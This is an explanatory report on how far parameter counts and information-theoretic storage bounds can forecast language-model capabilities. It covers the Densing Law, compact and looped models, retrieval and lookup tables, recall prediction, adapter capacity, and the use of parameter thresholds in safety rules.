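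## What the bounds can and cannot forecast about capabilities

A forecast that a model with *P* parameters can't do some task *X* depends on four premises:

1. Doing *X* takes at least *B* bits of stored information.
2. A parameter stores at most *c* bits.
3. All of these bits have to be in the parameters.
4. Longer computation can't replace any of them.

If all four are true, the model needs at least *B*/*c* parameters. How well they hold differs between tasks, for example between naming obscure researchers and solving competition mathematics.

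### Naming obscure researchers

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, 345 of the questions ask for a computer scientist's research field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper, a co-author or an institution. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

These answers do require stored bits, but surprisingly few. With 32 equally likely fields and 10,000 equally likely institutions, an answer takes about 18.3 bits. Answers for ten million researchers would take 183 million bits, or about 92 million parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A small model trained only on a directory of researchers could therefore probably give every researcher's field and institution. A general-purpose model needs to be far larger because its training text mentions a vast number of other facts at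 least as often as these, and training favours common facts. The forecast therefore depends mostly on what else the model learns.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the figure of 2 bits per parameter but did not prove that it is a limit. They trained their models on each fact 1,000 times. The web rarely mentions an obscure researcher that often, so a real model may store much less about such people.

The bits have to be in the parameters only if the model can't look anything up. Longer computation can't replace stored facts, since a stranger's employer can't be calculated from their name, but it can help a model recall them. The first version of the test estimated *Grok-4.20* at 540 billion parameters when it reasoned before answering and 110 billion when it didn't. Corrections by Benjamin and Lawrence, outside researchers who reanalysed the test, reduced this gap from a factor of 4.9 to 3.9, and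 the gap for *Claude Opus 4.6* from 2.2 to 1.2.

### Solving competition mathematics

Nobody knows how many bits competition mathematics requires. Memorizing the 30 AIME answers from one year takes only 299 bits, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For new problems, a short program could list all possible formal proofs in order of length and check each one. It would eventually find a proof of any statement that has one, but it would take far too long to be useful. A large minimum size for mathematics could therefore only come from a limit on computing time, and nobody has proved such a minimum.

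Longer computation can replace some stored bits, but how many depends on the method. With blind guessing, each doubling of the number of attempts makes up for one missing bit, so a million attempts replace about 20 bits, and only if something can recognize the right answer. Deduction is far more efficient, since a network that has stored the rule for multiplication can work out any number of products without storing them.

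Recent models suggest that competition mathematics needs fewer parameters than it once seemed to. AI Aggregator, a site that compares models, lists Google's *Gemma 4 31B* at 89.2% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on the 2024 exam in DeepSeek's own tests and 73.3% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but a forecast in early 2025 that 31 billion parameters were too few to match R1 would probably have been wrong.

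Some designs use more computation in place of parameters. *Inkling 2 Mini*, a 26-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it beats the slightly larger *Qwen3.8-27B* on coding tests.

### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated how fast the number of parameters needed for a given test score is falling. They define a model's capability density as:

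density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. To estimate it, Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters. They fitted one formula that predicts the codelength of correct answers from a model's size and training data, and another that converts this codelength into a test score. They then worked backwards from a model's score to its effective size, assuming the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. A model with 9 billion parameters that scores like a reference model with 27 billion has a density of 3.

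In an analysis of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year. A score that needs 70 billion parameters today would need 6.5 billion in a year and 56 million in three years. At 2 bits per parameter, 56 million parameters hold about 112 million bits, roughly a fifth of the facts about Allen-Zhu and Li's 10 million invented people. The trend therefore can't continue for long on any test that requires a large store of arbitrary facts, but the known bounds don't determine when it must stop on other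 tests.

One objection to the method is that it extrapolates effective sizes far beyond the reference models. *Gemma-2-9B* has a density of about 3, so its effective size is more than 30 times that of the largest reference model. The reference models also trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion the definition assumes. Benjamin and Lawrence consider the result suspect because it relies on tiny in-house models and doesn't control for obvious confounders. They also ask whether developers are simply spending more computation on training small models.

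Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better data. *Llama-1* was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and *Llama-3* on 15 trillion. If data is the main cause, the law mostly describes how poorly early models used their parameters and reveals little about the minimum number of parameters a task requires. They also acknowledge that some developers tune their models to the tests, and that the measure does not account for how much computation a model uses to answer.

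They also found that compressing a large model usually doesn't increase density. Among the pruned and distilled models they examined, only *Gemma-2-9B* was denser than its original. They suspect that developers didn't train the others enough after compression.

### How small the best compact models are

The Densing Law's data end in April 2025, but small models have continued to improve. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) points out that this model, with 27 billion parameters, came within one point of *GLM-5.2*, with 753 billion, and a version of *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, with 1.7 trillion. In August 2026, a model could therefore almost match one with 63 times as many parameters on this index, which combines many tests.

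Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, appears to have changed the scale since then, so its newer scores are not comparable with that 52. The table combines figures from the company's article on *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B* (2026) with the score it gave *Inkling 2 Mini* in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36 billion | 14 |
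| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30 billion | 6 |

Within this group, size predicts the score poorly. The 15-billion-parameter model beats one twice as large, even though it uses only 2.8 billion parameters on each token. But it writes an average of 84,000 tokens per task, so part of its performance comes from long computation.

Artificial Analysis also describes knowledge as a relative strength of this model. On a test that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, it scored −2, compared with −6 for *Qwen3.8 27B*. But a model that declined every question would score zero, so its higher score doesn't show that the smaller model has stored more facts.

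### Whether only reasoning gets cheaper

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that the Densing Law applies to skills but not to facts. It divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language. Better training can shrink the shares for procedures and language, but facts still need the same number of bits. The main evidence is the flat time trend in recall of obscure facts. Benjamin and Lawrence argue that this trend does not falsify the Densing Law, which was never about recall of rare facts.

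Another test of the difference is whether knowledge benefits more from extra parameters than reasoning does. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of different sizes with the same amount of computation. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so for a fixed budget, a larger model must train on less text. With the study's smallest budget, a model with 100 million parameters could train on 10 billion tokens, and one with 200 million on 5 billion.

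For each compute budget, the model size that gave correct answers the highest probability depended on the task. Questions about facts favoured larger models trained on less text, while programming tasks, which stood in for reasoning, favoured smaller models trained on more. The pattern held on the tests where it first appeared and on others that the researchers had set aside.

The training data could have caused this, because 58% of it was rich in factual knowledge and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the shares. More code in the training data made larger models better for programming, but when the two shares were equal, the best model for factual questions was still larger than the best model for programming. They suggest this is because facts are harder to compress.

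The result supports the distinction between facts and skills, but the effect is much smaller than the Densing Law might suggest. At the smallest budget, changing the training data shifted the best model size for a skill by almost 50%, and changing the test data used to pick that size shifted it by more than 30%. At the three largest budgets, changing the test data still shifted it by more than 10%. These are differences in how to divide a training budget, so they don't determine how small a model with either ability could be. The experiments that varied the mix of training data used only the smallest budget.

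### Keeping the bits somewhere else

A retrieval system searches documents and adds relevant passages to the question, so a model can answer from information that is not in its parameters. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this on small open models of three sizes. Without added passages, larger models answered more questions correctly. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised accuracy on one set of questions 4.4-fold for the smallest model, 3.2-fold for the middle one and 2.6-fold for the largest, so the ratio between the largest and smallest models' accuracy shrank by about 40%. The test did not include the search itself, which in practice also has to find the right passage.

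The counting argument still applies to the whole system, including the documents, but it no longer limits the network. A model that can search and read can easily name obscure researchers by using search engines and databases. Similarly, a calculator or proof checker can do part of the work in mathematics.

A long prompt can also supply information, but it holds much less than a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a million-token prompt contains at most 16.6 million bits. About 8 million parameters could store that much. Still, one relevant sentence may be enough to answer a single question.

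Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer of fixed size can reproduce *n* examples of length *N* from a prompt whose length grows roughly as √(nN). In their experiment, trained prompt vectors stored about a sixteenth as much as a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters, so ordinary training fell far short of what the proof shows is possible.

A network can also keep many of its parameters in tables and look up only a few at a time. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University built such a system, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. At each position in a text, Engram takes the last few tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalization. Several fixed formulas, called hash functions, turn them into row numbers in large tables of trained vectors. The network then compares the vectors it finds with the context, scales them down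 if they don't fit, and adds them to its activity.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. The tables can therefore be kept in ordinary memory instead of the scarce, expensive memory of a graphics processor. Moving a table with 100 billion parameters there slowed the model by less than 3%. Such a table counts towards the total number of parameters, so the lower bound on storage still applies. But nobody could infer how many facts the model could hold from either the number of active parameters or the amount of graphics memory.

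Cheng and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed number of parameters between Engram's tables and the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The model did best when the tables got about 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token. Giving the tables nearly all of these parameters made the model worse, because tables can't replace computation that depends on context.

The 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat an ordinary mixture of experts by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues explain that the early layers no longer have to piece together common names and phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Because better storage improved both scores, it is harder to divide parameters neatly into those for facts and those for reasoning.

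### Forecasts based on information measures

Instead of starting from size alone, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, predict a model's recall from its size and its training text together. Their measure, size-dependent mutual information (SMI), rests on how closely the text connects the subject of a fact, such as a company, with the answer, such as the city of its headquarters. An earlier version, *Beyond Scaling* (2025), gives the formula:

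I = P(s,o) × log(P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o)))

Here P(s) is the share of paragraphs that mention the subject, P(o) is the share that mention the answer, and P(s,o) is the share that mention both. The measure is higher when the two often appear together and rarely appear apart. In the paper's example, models recall Nvidia's headquarters more easily than Apple's because "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. Suppose each company appears with its city in one paragraph in a million, and each city appears in one in 100,000. If Apple appears in one paragraph in 1,000 and Nvidia in one in 50,000, the logarithm is 6.6 bits for Apple and 12.3 for Nvidia.

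The next step takes the logarithm of *I*, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and raises it to the power of 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the model's size in billions of parameters. For a fact with a rescaled value of 0.5, SMI is 0.25 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.45 for one with 7 billion and 0.47 for one with 13 billion.

The earlier version tested this on 12,468 facts and four models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. SMI accounted for 84% to 86% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68% to 75% for counting how often the subject and answer appear together. Jiang and colleagues later extended the test to 24 models, and SMI accounted for more than 70% of the variation in those above 1 billion parameters.

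These figures show that the training text is a good guide to which facts a model recalls, but they are weaker evidence for the effect of size because the earlier version fitted each model separately. Within one model, the exponent is the same for every fact, so it changes the shape of the fitted curve but not the order of the facts. Predictions for single facts are also much less reliable than the percentages suggest. The mean squared error was about 0.05, or a typical error of about 22 percentage points.

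Jiang and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone can achieve only limited recall, and they recommend adding retrieval. However, the earlier formula itself puts an upper limit on SMI. In the example, SMI can never exceed 0.5, and a model with 13 billion parameters is already close to that limit. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that recall kept rising among models with hundreds of billions of parameters. SMI therefore seems more useful for comparing facts or choosing training data than for forecasting what a much larger model will recall.

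Information measures can also help predict when an adapter is too small. *Bits That Count* uses excess description length, the information from training that carries over to new examples, to estimate how much a given number of trainable parameters can absorb. It reports that these limits reliably predict when LoRA will do worse than training the whole network. For example, an adapter with 3 million parameters that can absorb 2 bits per parameter has room for 6 million bits, so it should be large enough for a task that requires 1 million bits but not for one that requires 10 million.

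Donoway and colleagues expect adapters to start falling short at fewer bits per parameter when training draws out an existing ability than when it teaches a new one. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of training is involved to apply the limit.

Adapters fall short on data with little structure. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025), the best LoRA adapter on one artificial mapping needed 4.5 bits more than the unavoidable minimum to encode an answer, while full training needed 2.1 bits more. The paper attributes the adapter's shortfall to limited capacity. But full training was also far from the minimum, so incomplete training may explain part of the difference.

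### Parameter count in rules

A rule could use parameter count as a sign of capability, for example by requiring safety tests only for models above a certain size. The count is easy to define for a finished model, and a developer can't change it by training on test questions. It also limits how many arbitrary facts a model can hold without outside help.

For many dangerous tasks, skill may matter more than the number of memorized facts, and no comparable lower bound is known for skills. If the Densing Law continued to hold, a model with 9 billion parameters could match a 100-billion-parameter model from a year earlier, so a threshold of 100 billion parameters would, within a year, exempt models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Developers could also stay under the threshold by keeping facts in a database or having a small model reason for longer. A rule would have to specify whether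 it counts active or total parameters, and whether it includes lookup tables.

Larger models aren't necessarily better at every task either. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that very large models are worse at detecting attacks because they tend to correct the unusual input that would reveal an attack. Its theory predicts that performance peaks at a middle size. But the evidence is thin, because the prediction depends on an assumed formula and the main comparison covers only 12 models, one of which had special training and needed a separate curve.

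A little further training can draw out an existing ability without changing the parameter count, which is another problem for rules based on size. The lay summary of *Bits That Count* suggests measuring how little information it takes to unlock an ability, which would help distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous skill from one that has it but doesn't show it.

A high parameter count is therefore a better reason to test a model than a low count is to skip testing. A very large model may have broad knowledge that a few tests would miss, but a small one could still have a dangerous skill, especially if it can look up facts it lacks.
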